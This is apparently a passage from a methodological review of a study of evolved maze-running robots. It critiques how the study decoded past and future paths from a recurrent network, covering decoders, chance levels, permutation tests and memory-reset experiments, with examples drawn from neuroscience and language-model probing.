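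Duvelle and colleagues also propose comparing the similarity of activity patterns. Codes for routes should be more alike when the routes overlap, while labels for task states only have to differ from one another. In the robot's maze, route codes for arms 1 and 2 would be more alike than those for arms 1 and 3. The test is not decisive for brains, because the hippocampus seems to make the activity patterns for very similar memories less alike.

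For past paths, the task should separate memory of the last arm from memory of the set of arms visited. In one trial, the robot might visit arm 1, then arm 3, and be heading to arm 4. In another, it might visit arm 2, then arm 3, and also be heading to arm 4. The lap number, last arm and next arm are the same, so if a decoder can distinguish these trials on the central corridor, the hidden state must contain something about the older visit. A test for the last arm alone could compare 1 then 3 with 3 then 1, again with arm 4 next.

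The set of arms the robot has visited is also its task state, because only the unvisited arms still hold a reward. Comparing laps cannot separate visited arms from task state unless the experimenter changes the reward rule.

### Differences in movement

A rat that is about to turn left may already be running closer to the left wall. Cells that respond to speed, heading or position will then fire differently on left-turn and right-turn laps even if they encode neither the past nor the future path. In the T-maze study by Wood and colleagues, controlling for speed, heading and lateral position lowered the share of cells that fired differently on the two kinds of lap from 94% to 67%.

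Kinsky and colleagues excluded the part of the stem where they could see the mice starting to turn, and controlled for speed and lateral position. In each mouse, between 72% and 89% of splitter cells still distinguished the upcoming turn. *Hierarchical organization of context in the hippocampal episodic code* likewise reports that speed, heading and lateral position were not the main source of the path signal in rats. Li and colleagues controlled only for speed when identifying splitter cells.

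These corrections cover only what the researchers measured. *Neural Correlates of Position, Progress, and Action During Reward-Guided Sequence Navigation*, a master's thesis at the University of Lethbridge (Gupta, 2024), shows how much they might miss. Rats ran learned sequences between reward zones on a circular table while electrodes recorded from their medial prefrontal cortex. As a rat approached a zone, the population activity was more similar across runs with the same next turn than across runs with different next turns, which looked like a plan for a future action.

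Gupta then used conditional decoding, which holds the current stretch fixed, on stretches that could lead to either turn. In one session the sequence was 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 3, so the run from zone 4 to zone 7 led once to zone 5 and once to zone 3. Across such stretches, the accuracy of decoding the next turn peaked near chance. One neuron that had seemed to predict the next turn fired more when the rat approached the zone along a more curved path. Gupta attributes the apparent code to movements that prepare for the turn, but leaves open whether they explain all of it.

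Zou and colleagues report no control for movement. Their robot's camera and proximity sensors feed into the hidden state at every step, so even a small difference in position or heading could help the decoder. Training the same decoder on the 91 sensor readings instead of the 50 activities would be a simple check. If it did as well, the decoder's success could be explained without memory or planning in the network.

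A simulation also allows a control that is hard to achieve with animals. Each time the robot reaches a chosen point on the central corridor, the researcher can save its hidden state, reset the robot to a standard position, heading and speed, restore the hidden state and let it continue. The sensor readings are then the same on every lap, at least until the robot's own steering makes them differ again. To keep them identical for longer, the researcher can disconnect the network from the robot and feed it one recorded sequence of readings, o*, from each saved state:

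h*_t = f(h*_{t−1}, o*_t)

If a decoder can still predict the next arm after a second of this, or about 16 steps, it must be using something the network carried over from before the reset. The closest animal equivalent is the experiment with a head-fixed rat on a moving treadmill, where the apparatus controlled the rat's position, heading and speed. Most cells still met that study's unusually broad definition of a splitter.

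A failure to decode after the reset would be harder to interpret. The network may never have received the mid-corridor view while in a state produced by driving along the left wall, and this mismatch could erase a signal that would survive in normal driving. The robot's position and heading might also have encoded its choice, and the reset would remove that information.

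## How the decoder works and what counts as chance

Even in a well-designed task, the result of a decoding experiment depends on the decoder and on the accuracy it has to beat. Zou and colleagues used one of the simplest decoders available, and a simple decoder can miss a strong code. Guessing each option with equal probability, the obvious comparison, can be too low a baseline.

### The nearest-template decoder

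The decoder predicts the path by comparing the activities r on a test lap with a template m_k for each path k, which is the average activity on that path in the same part of the corridor. It picks the k that minimises ‖r − m_k‖. It can do this bin by bin, or add up the squared distances over a whole segment and make one prediction per pass. Zou and colleagues don't specify which they did, but they list an average error in bins next to each accuracy, which suggests they compared bin by bin.

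With two paths, this rule is linear. Squaring and expanding the distances shows that the decoder picks path 1 when

(m_1 − m_2) · (r − (m_1 + m_2)/2) > 0

The decoder therefore weights each unit in proportion to the difference between its two averages. The weight doesn't depend on how much the unit varies from lap to lap, and the decoder can make errors as a result.

Suppose a network has two units. Unit A averages +0.1 on path 1 and −0.1 on path 2, with noise (the standard deviation from lap to lap) of 0.05. Unit B is unrelated to the path and averages zero on both, with noise of 1. Unit A alone would identify the path on about 98% of laps, because the midpoint between its two averages is two standard deviations from each.

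Now suppose each template is an average over seven trials. An average of seven readings of unit B has a standard deviation of 1/√7, or 0.38, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(2/7), or 0.53. The true difference is zero, but the templates will typically differ by about 0.53 on unit B, compared with 0.2 on unit A. If we take B's difference to be 0.53 and A's templates to be exact, the left side of the inequality has these values on a path-1 lap:

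mean = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

standard deviation = √((0.2 × 0.05)² + (0.53 × 1)²) ≈ 0.53

The mean is less than 4% of the standard deviation, so the decoder is right only about 52% of the time. Accuracy rises very slowly with more data. With an error of typical size, it is about 52% for 15 trials per template and 67% for 1,000. Accuracy depends only on the ratios, so dividing all the activities by ten would not change it.

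The remedy is to divide each unit's squared distance by its noise variance:

distance² = Σ_i (r_i − m_{k,i})² / σ_i²

Unit A's difference now has a weight of 0.2/0.05² = 80 and unit B's a weight of 0.53, which brings accuracy back to about 98%. Rescaling every unit to the same overall standard deviation and then computing ordinary distances is a cruder fix, but it would still give about 95%.

Units can also share noise. If a third unit fluctuates with unit A but doesn't depend on the path, subtracting it from A reduces the noise in A. Using this shared noise requires the full noise covariance matrix Σ, and the decoder then measures the squared Mahalanobis distance, (r − m_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m_k). For 50 units, Σ has 1,275 distinct entries, and 15 trials on each of two paths are too few for an invertible estimate. Brain recordings present the same problem. *Learning-related population dynamics in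 right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) solves it by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia* instead shrinks the estimate towards a simpler one, using only the training data.

Unequal noise is plausible in the robot's network because its units differed widely in activity. The same decoder successfully decoded the next path, but it could still have missed a past-path signal carried by less active units.

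### Regularised linear classifiers

A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum of the activities, but it fits the weights directly to the labelled data. For two paths, it estimates the probability of path 1 as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b))), with z_i = (h_i − μ_i)/σ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of unit i in the training data. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

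J = −(1/N) Σ_n [y_n log p_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − p_n)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where y_n is 1 if training example n came from path 1 and 0 otherwise. The first term is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. The second is the regularisation: it penalises large weights, so that the classifier relies less on accidents of a small data set. With more than two paths, the classifier computes one weighted sum per path and converts the sums into probabilities.

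Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, fitted this probe to the hidden states of two language models. It predicted which states from a written chain of reasoning would produce the correct answer when copied into a run without one. The probe's weights pointed in quite a different direction from the difference between the two classes. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 would mean the same direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas explain that a classifier can put weight on a unit just to cancel noise that the unit shares with informative units. A large weight is therefore not evidence that a unit encodes the path.

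### Holding out whole episodes

Hidden states one step apart are nearly identical. If a researcher randomly assigns individual steps to the training and test sets, almost every test state has a near-copy in the training set, and the decoder can succeed by matching a state to its lap. Each episode (for the robot, each trial) therefore has to be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

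Mehrafarin and Konstas did the equivalent for their language models. They divided the questions into five groups, or folds, kept all the states from a question in the same fold, and scored each fold with a probe trained on the other four. They chose the penalty α by a second round of cross-validation inside the four training folds, so the test fold had no influence on any setting. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a less strict split, training decoders on the first 75% of each episode of a foraging game and testing them on the last 25%. With this split, anything that stays constant during an episode can help the decoder.

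Zou and colleagues held out whole trials but tested on only the last five of each robot's 20. Using each group of five trials once as the test set would have given four times as many test passes from the same recordings.

### When only a nonlinear decoder works

Linear methods cannot decode some codes. Suppose that unit 1 is randomly +1 or −1 on each lap, and that unit 2 has the same sign as unit 1 after the left arm and the opposite sign after the right arm. The two units together determine the last arm perfectly. But each unit averages zero after either arm, so both templates are (0, 0) and the nearest-template decoder performs at chance. The linear classifier also fails, because when the two classes have the same mean, the weights that minimise J are all zero and the classifier gives the same probabilities on every lap.

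A small neural network can solve this. With one hidden layer, it computes

output = W_2 g(W_1 h), with g(x) = max(0, x)

and four hidden units are enough for the example:

score = g(h_1 + h_2) + g(−h_1 − h_2) − g(h_1 − h_2) − g(h_2 − h_1)

The score is +2 when the signs match and −2 when they differ.

Trained recurrent networks can produce codes that are even harder to decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a random sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. Networks with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences exactly. Neither a linear probe nor a standard nonlinear one could decode the sequence from the hidden state at the end of the input. These networks stored a symbol in the same direction regardless of its place in the sequence, and marked that place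 by the size of the activity. To recover the sequence, a decoder has to identify the largest component, subtract it, and look for the next. A probe designed to do this was about 98% accurate.

The largest networks in the study, with 512 or more units, stored each place in the sequence in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks had too few dimensions to do this, since 30 symbols in nine places would need about 300 distinguishable directions in a 64-dimensional space. The robot's network was about as small, with 50 units, but it had to store only four arms, so it had much less need for such compression.

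### Control tasks

A more powerful decoder, given enough data, may succeed by memorising the right answer for each kind of input, even if the hidden state does not represent the variable in any organised way.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for probes of language models. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a model's representation of it. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. Since these labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

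| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one is far better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about the representation. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular method that randomly disables units during training, did not reliably help.

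A maze has no vocabulary, so the control must attach its random labels to something else that recurs in both training and test trials, such as the lap number. Each lap number could be given a random arm label that stays the same in every trial. A decoder that does well on this task can tell which lap it is, and if the agent has a routine, that may be enough to predict the real arm. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a control of this kind by assigning random labels according to a state's position in the chain of reasoning. They scored probes by the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, for which chance is 0.5. In one model, the real probe averaged 0.84 and the control 0.62. A second control, which shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, scored 0.55, so the real probe was using much more than position.

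A simpler alternative is to train a decoder on the suspect variable alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares probes of an AI agent's hidden state with a baseline that uses only measures of the run's progress. For the robot, the baseline would use the lap number and the time since the trial began.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which fix a random label for each word, are pure memory exercises that look nothing like real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe appeared to be the least selective because it reached 74% on the control task, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation holds no information about a random task. In mazes, too, a high control score doesn't necessarily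 mean that the decoder is too powerful, because even a weak decoder will do well on the lap-number control if the hidden state encodes the lap number very clearly.

### How accurate is guessing?

If the true arm is k with probability p_k, and a decoder that knows nothing about it guesses k with probability q_k, the expected accuracy is

Σ_k p_k q_k

With four arms, guesses made independently of the correct arm are right 25% of the time if either the arms or the guesses are evenly split. If both are split 50/30/10/10, the expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 36%. With the same split, a decoder that always guesses the most frequent arm is right 50% of the time.

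A nearest-template decoder tends to choose rarely used arms less often than the others. A template averaged over n trials still contains some noise, which increases its squared distance from any test state by, on average, the total noise variance divided by n. Templates for rarely used arms are averaged over fewer trials, so noise adds more to their distances.

In a perfect trial, the robot used each arm once, so its choices were evenly split. But the mean fitness of 3.65 corresponds to about three different arms per trial. If a robot always skipped the same arm and used the other three equally, random guesses in the same proportions would be right 33% of the time on segment 1, where the decoder scored 41%. On segment 3-2, the decoder scored 69%. If a robot took one of the two arms there on 70% of its passes, always guessing that arm would score slightly higher than the decoder. Zou and colleagues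 do not report how often the robots used each arm.

Computing accuracy separately for each arm and averaging the results avoids this problem. Guesses unrelated to the correct arm then score 25% on average, however the trials are divided among the arms.

Luck also matters in small samples. *See, Hear, or Feel*, a study of communication by brain signals, puts the upper bound of chance accuracy for a single participant in a four-choice experiment at 33% for 72 trials and 44% for 18. These bounds come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the trials are independent and that every guess has a 25% chance of being right.

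### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates chance from the data. The researcher computes the decoder's accuracy T, shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis (including the training) to get an accuracy T_b, and does this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. Uneven arms and the decoder's own biases affect the shuffled runs as much as the real one, so they do not inflate the result.

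Deciding what to shuffle is the difficult part. As *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) points out, every shuffling procedure assumes something about what the data would look like if there were no effect. Shuffling the labels of single time steps assumes that the steps are independent. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies that kind of shuffle to pairs of unrelated random walks to measure how badly it fails.

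Laps aren't independent either, because a robot that has just visited arm 1 is less likely to go there next. It is safer to swap whole sequences of arms between trials of the same robot that have the same number of laps. If a robot follows the same routine on every trial, swapping leaves the labels unchanged, so every shuffled accuracy equals the real one and p is 1. This result is correct because the arm can't then be distinguished from the lap number. To test whether the hidden state contains information about the next arm that the last arm doesn't provide, one can shuffle the next-arm labels only among laps with the same last arm.

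### Slow drift

Two slowly changing signals often line up by accident, which is why the test shuffles whole trials or sessions. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a deliberately absurd demonstration from 2021, in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and an unrelated behavioural variable that either switched every 50 to 70 trials or drifted like the neurons. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations of each type.

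Testing on held-out data did not prevent the error. When Harris held out random trials, the neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in every simulation. Holding out blocks of consecutive trials still produced false positives in 54% of simulations with the switching variable and 92% with the drifting one. The drift carries over from the training trials to nearby trials, so a chance relationship in one part of a session often continues into the next.

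Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found that this problem could account for a result reported by many studies, that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track how rewarding an action has been. They simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, and the standard analysis classified 42% of them as tracking the value of an action. It gave the same percentage for simulated neurons that really did track action value. Doubling the length of the experiment did not help, because the test's threshold drops as the number of trials grows while the accidental correlations remain.

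To solve this, they tested whether a neuron correlates more strongly with the values from its own session than with those from other sessions. This reduced false detections among the random-walk neurons to about the expected 10%, while still detecting 29% of the neurons that did track value. In one set of real recordings, the share of neurons that appeared to track an action's value fell from 32% to 3.6%.

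Harris recommends a similar test, which swaps the behavioural records between sessions, and advises having at least five sessions, since five can be ordered in 120 ways. If the experimenter generated the variable at random, an even better test is to draw new sequences by the same random rule and check whether the decoder predicts the real sequence better than the new ones. This test would apply directly if the doors in the maze had forced the robot through a random sequence of arms.

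The robot's network has fixed weights and its activity restarts at zero on each trial, so it cannot drift from one trial to the next. Activity could still drift within a trial, and it is nearly identical at neighbouring steps. If a pass along a corridor takes 100 steps, treating them as 100 independent observations could make the standard error ten times too small.

### Counting agents

The unit of analysis depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether one particular network contains a code can run that network many times and treat each trial as an observation. Testing whether networks evolved in this way generally develop the code requires treating each network as a single observation, which gives Zou and colleagues five observations.

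Their p-values are implausibly small for a sample of five robots, so the test probably used trials, passes or bins as its observations rather than robots. With five observations, a two-sided t-test gives p < 0.0001 only if the mean is more than 15 standard errors from chance. For a mean accuracy of 41% against 25%, the standard deviation across the five robots could be little more than 2 percentage points. If each robot made 20 test passes on segment 1, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points.

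Studies of people usually treat the participant as the unit of analysis. For example, *Context changes retrieval of prospective outcomes during decision deliberation* estimated each participant's chance level from 100 shuffles, then used a signed-rank test across participants to compare the real accuracies with these levels. With five robots, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.0625, so at least six would be needed to reach 0.05.

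Averaging over robots can also hide a code that only one robot has. If one robot had a past-path accuracy of 75% and the other four were at 50%, the average would be 55%, the figure Zou and colleagues report for segment 8-2. They give no results for individual robots.

### What a null result can rule out

An accuracy that isn't significantly above chance may mean that there is no code, or that there were too few observations to detect one. An interval shows which accuracies the data still allow. For an accuracy a measured on n independent passes, an approximate 95% interval is

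a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either side of the estimate for 25 passes, 14 for 50 and 10 for 100. Zou and colleagues do not report how many passes they tested. If each robot visited every arm once in each of its five test trials, there were 50 passes on each return corridor.

| Passes | Interval for 47% (segment 8-1) | Interval for 55% (segment 8-2) | Accuracy needed for significance | Chance of reaching it if true accuracy is 65% |
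|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% to 67% | 35% to 75% | 72% | 31% |
| 50 | 33% to 61% | 41% to 69% | 64% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% to 57% | 45% to 65% | 59% | 91% |

The last two columns are for a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level. If the true accuracy were 65%, an experiment with 50 passes would miss it more than a third of the time.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about evolved robots in general. With ten passes per robot, chance alone gives the five accuracies a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a t-interval based on five robots has a half-width of about 20 points instead of 14.

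It is also risky to conclude that the network encoded the next path and not the past one because only one result was significant. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same mistake in the striatum studies, which classified a neuron as tracking one action's value if it correlated significantly with that value and not with the other's. In their simulations, 38% of neurons that encoded choice probability met this criterion. It is better to compare the two accuracies directly. With 50 passes on each segment, the gap between 77% on segment 3-1 and 47% on segment 8-1 is 30 points, give or take 18, so that difference is probably real. The gap between 69% on segment 3-2 and 55% on segment 8-2 is 14 points, give or take 19, and could be zero.

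To show convincingly that a code is absent, a researcher should decide in advance on the smallest accuracy that would matter, such as 60%, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below it. An interval with a half-width of 5 points requires about 385 passes. Each trial provides two passes per return corridor, so this takes 193 trials, or about 35 minutes of computing per robot at the speed Zou and colleagues report for their simulator.

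## Whether the behaviour requires memory of the past path

Zou and colleagues inferred from the robots' behaviour that the network remembered the past path, even though they could not decode it. This inference could be wrong if the robots avoided repeats no better than chance, or if the memory was outside the network.

### Where a trace of the past can be

Let e_t be the state of everything outside the network at step t: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the doors. The sensors respond to e_t, the network updates its hidden state, and the wheels then change the robot's position:

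o_t = s(e_t)

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

e_{t+1} = g(e_t, h_t, noise)

If we know h_t and e_t, these equations give everything that follows, apart from fresh noise. Nothing from before step t appears in them separately, so

I(past; future | h_t, e_t) = 0

Once we know the hidden state and the state of the outside world, knowing which arms the agent has already visited cannot improve our prediction of the next one. *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2004) obtains the same independence by drawing the loop as a causal network of sensor, action, memory and "the rest of the world".

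The last arm P can therefore influence the next arm F only through h_t and e_t together, at every moment in between. This limits how strongly the two arms can be related:

I(P; F) ≤ I(P; h_t, e_t) = I(P; e_t) + I(P; h_t | e_t)

We can estimate the left-hand side from behaviour alone, using the order in which a robot visits the arms. If it is above zero, something carried information from one lap to the next. But whether the network remembered depends on the last term, which is the information the hidden state adds to that in the robot's position and surroundings. That term could be zero even if the robot never repeats an arm.

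### What random choice would score

The fitness formula that Zou and colleagues used lets us calculate what an imaginary robot without memory would score. The calculation is not theirs. It assumes a robot that picks one of the four arms at random on every lap, always gets home, and stops once it has found all four. The chance that it has missed a particular arm after n laps is (3/4)^n, so the expected number of different arms is

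E[D] = 4(1 − (3/4)^n)

The expected number of different arms visited in five laps is 3.05. The robot has a 4!/4⁴, or 9.4%, chance of finding all four arms in its first four laps, in which case it stops early, so it runs 4.91 laps on average. An average of 1.86 of those laps repeat an arm, so the expected fitness is 3.05 + 1 − 0.2 × 1.86 = 3.68.

| Strategy | Limit of 4 laps | 5 laps | 6 laps |
|---|---|---|---|
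| Always the same arm | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 3.48 | 3.68 | 3.81 |
| Random choice, but never the arm just visited | 3.93 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Fixed cycle through all four arms | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The evolved robots averaged 3.65 ± 0.14, about what random choice would score in five laps. A robot that remembered only the arm it had just left would have done better.

Zou and colleagues do not report how many laps the robots ran, but five is a reasonable guess. At about 875 steps per lap, the 5,000-step limit allows 5.7 laps. A robot that reached a sixth reward but ran out of time on the way home would have completed five of six routes, which also lowers the six-lap figure from 3.81 to 3.68. At the same speed, trials with random choice would last about 4,770 steps on average, compared with 4,644 ± 169 for the real trials. If the robots drove faster, they had time for more laps,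 and random choice would have scored higher.

Perfect trials are weaker evidence of memory than they seem, because a robot choosing arms at random would produce about nine of them in the 100 demo trials. Chance could also explain the near-perfect scores during evolution. Random choice finds all four arms within five laps in 23% of trials, and does this in five consecutive trials about once in 1,400 attempts. Each evolutionary run tested about 9,000 different genotypes. If most of them could drive well and none had any memory, we would still expect a few five-trial averages of 4.8 or more.

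This doesn't show that the robots chose at random. One of them could have had an excellent memory, since one score of 5 and four of 3.31 would also average 3.65. If a robot's choices on different laps are independent, it does best by choosing each arm with equal probability. A robot with a strong bias towards one arm would score less, so it might need some memory to reach 3.65. The real robots may also have lost points by failing to get home, which the imaginary robot never does.

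### The case for memory

The variation in the robots' choices is a better argument for memory than the score, but it doesn't show that the network records its past path. The network's update rule contains no randomness, so if the robot began every lap in exactly the same position with the same hidden state, and the simulator added no noise, it would visit the same arm every time and score 1.2 over five laps. The robots varied their choices, so something must have differed from lap to lap. It could have been a record of the arms visited, but small differences in position, or a few units oscillating out of step with the laps, would also produce variety without recording anything about the past path.

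If a robot's next arm depended on its last one, the robot must have kept some trace of the last arm during the trip home. The published probabilities do not quite establish this dependence, because a robot that favours one arm overall can appear to follow a rule. Two of the five robots, for example, tended to go to arm 1 after arm 3 and also after arm 4. They may have been following a routine, or they may simply have gone to arm 1 often. One could distinguish these explanations from the recorded order of visits alone, by checking whether the probabilities for the next arm differ according to the last arm.

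Even a reliable routine does not need the record of visited arms that Zou and colleagues assume. A robot that always follows the cycle 1, 4, 3, 2 can get a perfect score by storing only the last arm it visited or only the lap number. A robot that goes to arm 1 after either arm 3 or arm 4 does not need to remember which of the two it just left when it is on the return corridor they share, and the decoder failed to distinguish the two arms there.

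A more direct behavioural test would count how often the robot finds a new arm after visiting k of the four. Random choice succeeds with probability (4 − k)/4, which is 75%, 50% and 25% for k = 1, 2 and 3. Unlike fitness, this measure hardly depends on how fast the robot drives. Success rates well above these percentages would show that the robot's choices depended on its past, but not where it stored the information about that past.

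### What shuffling the weights disrupts

The drop in fitness when Zou and colleagues shuffled the recurrent weights does not by itself show that the robot needs memory. They reshuffled the weights at every time step, about 16 times a second. Because the wheels respond to the recurrent units, the same view of the same corridor then produces a different wheel command each time, so even a robot that needed no memory would steer badly.

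Shuffling the input or output weights lowered fitness about as much, and in all three conditions the trials ran almost to the time limit. Fitness was between 2.84 and 2.95 in each case, which slow driving could explain. Random choice would score 2.70 in two laps and 3.18 in three, so a robot that chose arms at random both before and after the shuffle could lose this much fitness just by finishing fewer laps. Lap counts would show whether that happened.

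Limiting a recurrent policy to recent observations can hurt its performance even when the task requires little memory. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, trained recurrent policies on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the current observation is nearly enough to choose an action. They then rebuilt the hidden state at every step from only the most recent observations. Using a single observation lowered the score. They think this probably happened because the policies had adapted to having earlier observations and the sudden cut put them in an unfamiliar situation.

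Comparing the robot with one that has no recurrent connections would not settle the question either. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, tested agents on simulated movement tasks with some of the readings hidden. On most of these tasks, recurrent agents without the hidden readings outperformed memoryless agents that had all the readings, so the recurrent networks must have helped in some way besides supplying the missing information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) therefore separately measures how well memory makes up for missing observations and the side effects of adding a memory model, such as extra parameters.

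Tao and colleagues recommend comparing agents that differ only in how much they can observe. For the maze, one could evolve a second set of robots with four extra inputs that show which arms they have already visited. If these robots scored close to 5 while the originals stayed at 3.65, the originals were missing useful information.

### Memory in position and heading

Roboticists have long known that a robot can pass some memory tests without any internal memory. In the simplest version, a light appears on one side of a T-maze's stem, and the robot must turn to that side when it later reaches the junction. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, evolved a network for this task that could switch to a new set of sensor-to-motor weights whenever a special unit became active. In the simplest maze the unit never became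 active, so the robot always responded to the same sensor readings in the same way. If the light had been on the left, the robot followed the left wall to the goal. Otherwise it drove on until it faced the far wall and turned right. The network stored nothing, so the robot's position and heading must have preserved the information about the light until the robot reached the junction.

The network used its memory in harder mazes, but not always to store information about the lights. In one maze with two lights and two junctions, it switched weights once per run, and in three of the four light combinations something other than the lights triggered the switch. Ziemke and Thieme describe the network's internal parameters as "anticipating future behavior rather than representing the past". A task can therefore require information about the past even if the network stores only what to do next.

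Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, studied a maze closer to the triple T-maze. Two green objects in the first corridor showed the robot which way to turn at each of two junctions, and so which of four destinations to head for. Their best robot without internal state reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials. It moved sideways in response to each object, and its position at the first junction affected which way and how tightly it turned. The turn put it on one side or the other of the next corridor, which set up the second turn. A small neural network could predict the destination with 84% accuracy from the robot's position and heading 40 cm before the first junction.

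Robots with internal states did better. The best one whose internal units were not connected to one another scored 92.8%, and the best fully recurrent one scored 96.3%. To find out what the robots relied on, Carvalho and Nolfi moved them during a trial to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination. The robot without internal state and the one with unconnected units went to the new destination 98% of the time, so position still determined where the second robot went, despite its internal states and nearly perfect record. The recurrent robot got back to its original destination in 60% of cases. This fell to 20% when the experimenters held it still for one second after the move, and to zero after three seconds, so its network kept information from before the move, but only briefly.

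The robot in the triple T-maze had similar opportunities. It came home by a different corridor from each side of the maze. If it cut the corner differently from each side, it would enter the central corridor at a slightly different position or angle, which its proximity sensors could detect. Zou and colleagues do not say when the doors reopened, so a door still closed from the previous lap could be another clue. The robot could tell the side of the last arm from these traces more easily than the arm itself, because both arms on a side share a return corridor. But knowing the side would be enough for a habit such as going left after coming from the right.

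Agents can also come to rely on marks in their surroundings without being rewarded for it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained agents with no recurrent state to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 weights per action did better when the shortest path was visible than an agent with 64 weights per action did without a visible path. In another version, the agent left a fading trail, which at one network size let it match or beat a larger agent without one. Martin and colleagues describe this as external memory. However, fixed landmarks, which contain no information about the agent's past, also helped in some cases, so the marks may have helped partly by making places easier to recognise.

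Other maze robots have clearly stored the past in their networks. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, Blynel (2003) evolved robots to find a reward in one arm of a T-maze and return to the same arm over the next four trials. The network's activity carried over from trial to trial, and one unit's state at the end of a trial differed sharply depending on where the reward had been. In *Exploring the T-Maze*, Blynel and Floreano (2003) extended this approach to double T-mazes. The triple T-maze robots could have worked in the same way, but we can't determine from their success rate whether they did.

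### Resetting the network at home

A cleaner test than shuffling would set all 50 activities to zero each time the robot gets home and leave the weights unchanged. Trials already begin this way, so the network has evolved to start driving from zero activity, and any change in its choices would be much easier to attribute to lost memory than to bad steering. Blynel used such a reset between blocks of trials, after which one robot went back to its default of turning right. He also started that robot's key unit at different values, with the other units at zero. It turned left every time for values below −0.3 and right for values above −0.1. It drove unsteadily for a couple of seconds but got through the maze in every case.

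Resetting the network leaves any trace in the robot's position untouched, so a full test would vary both:

| | Robot left where it is | Robot moved to the standard starting position and heading |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state kept | Normal behaviour | Only the hidden state can carry the past |
| Hidden state set to zero | Only position and surroundings can carry the past | Every lap starts like the first |

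In each condition, the researcher would measure how strongly the next arm depends on the previous one, and how often the robot finds a new arm. The doors would have to be in their starting positions for the two conditions on the right. The bottom-right condition also gives each robot its own memoryless baseline, which would be better than the random-choice calculation because it includes that robot's biases and any noise in the simulator.

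Moving the robot matters because an agent can recover erased information from its position. Klyubin and colleagues evolved simple agents on a grid, started each one with information in its memory, and erased the memory after 15 steps. By step 30 the agents had recovered some of the information, because their earlier movements had left them in positions that depended on it. In the maze, a decoder might find the last arm in the hidden state halfway up the central corridor, even if the reset at home had erased that information.

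A measure from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could separate the two kinds of memory without moving the robot. For each past observation x_t, they calculate how much a small change in it would alter the network's later outputs, and average the size of this effect to get a weight w_t. The average distance that the network looks back from step T is then

ρ = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

The calculation holds all the other observations fixed, so an earlier observation can affect the output only through the hidden state. For the maze, the individual weights would be more useful than the average, which would mostly reflect steering's dependence on the last few steps. The most relevant weights are those from about half a lap to a full lap back, when the robot was in the previous arm. The weights measure only the effect of small changes, so the reset is still the better test of whether the robot's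 choices depend on what its network has stored.

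## Why needed information can be missing from a readout

Zou and colleagues believe the robot needed a record of its past path. If they are right and its network held one, a weak decoder or too few test laps could explain why they didn't find it. But even a powerful decoder with plenty of data can miss a memory if it targets the wrong variable, or if the network has turned the memory into a plan, keeps changing the memory's format, or stores it in something other than unit activity.

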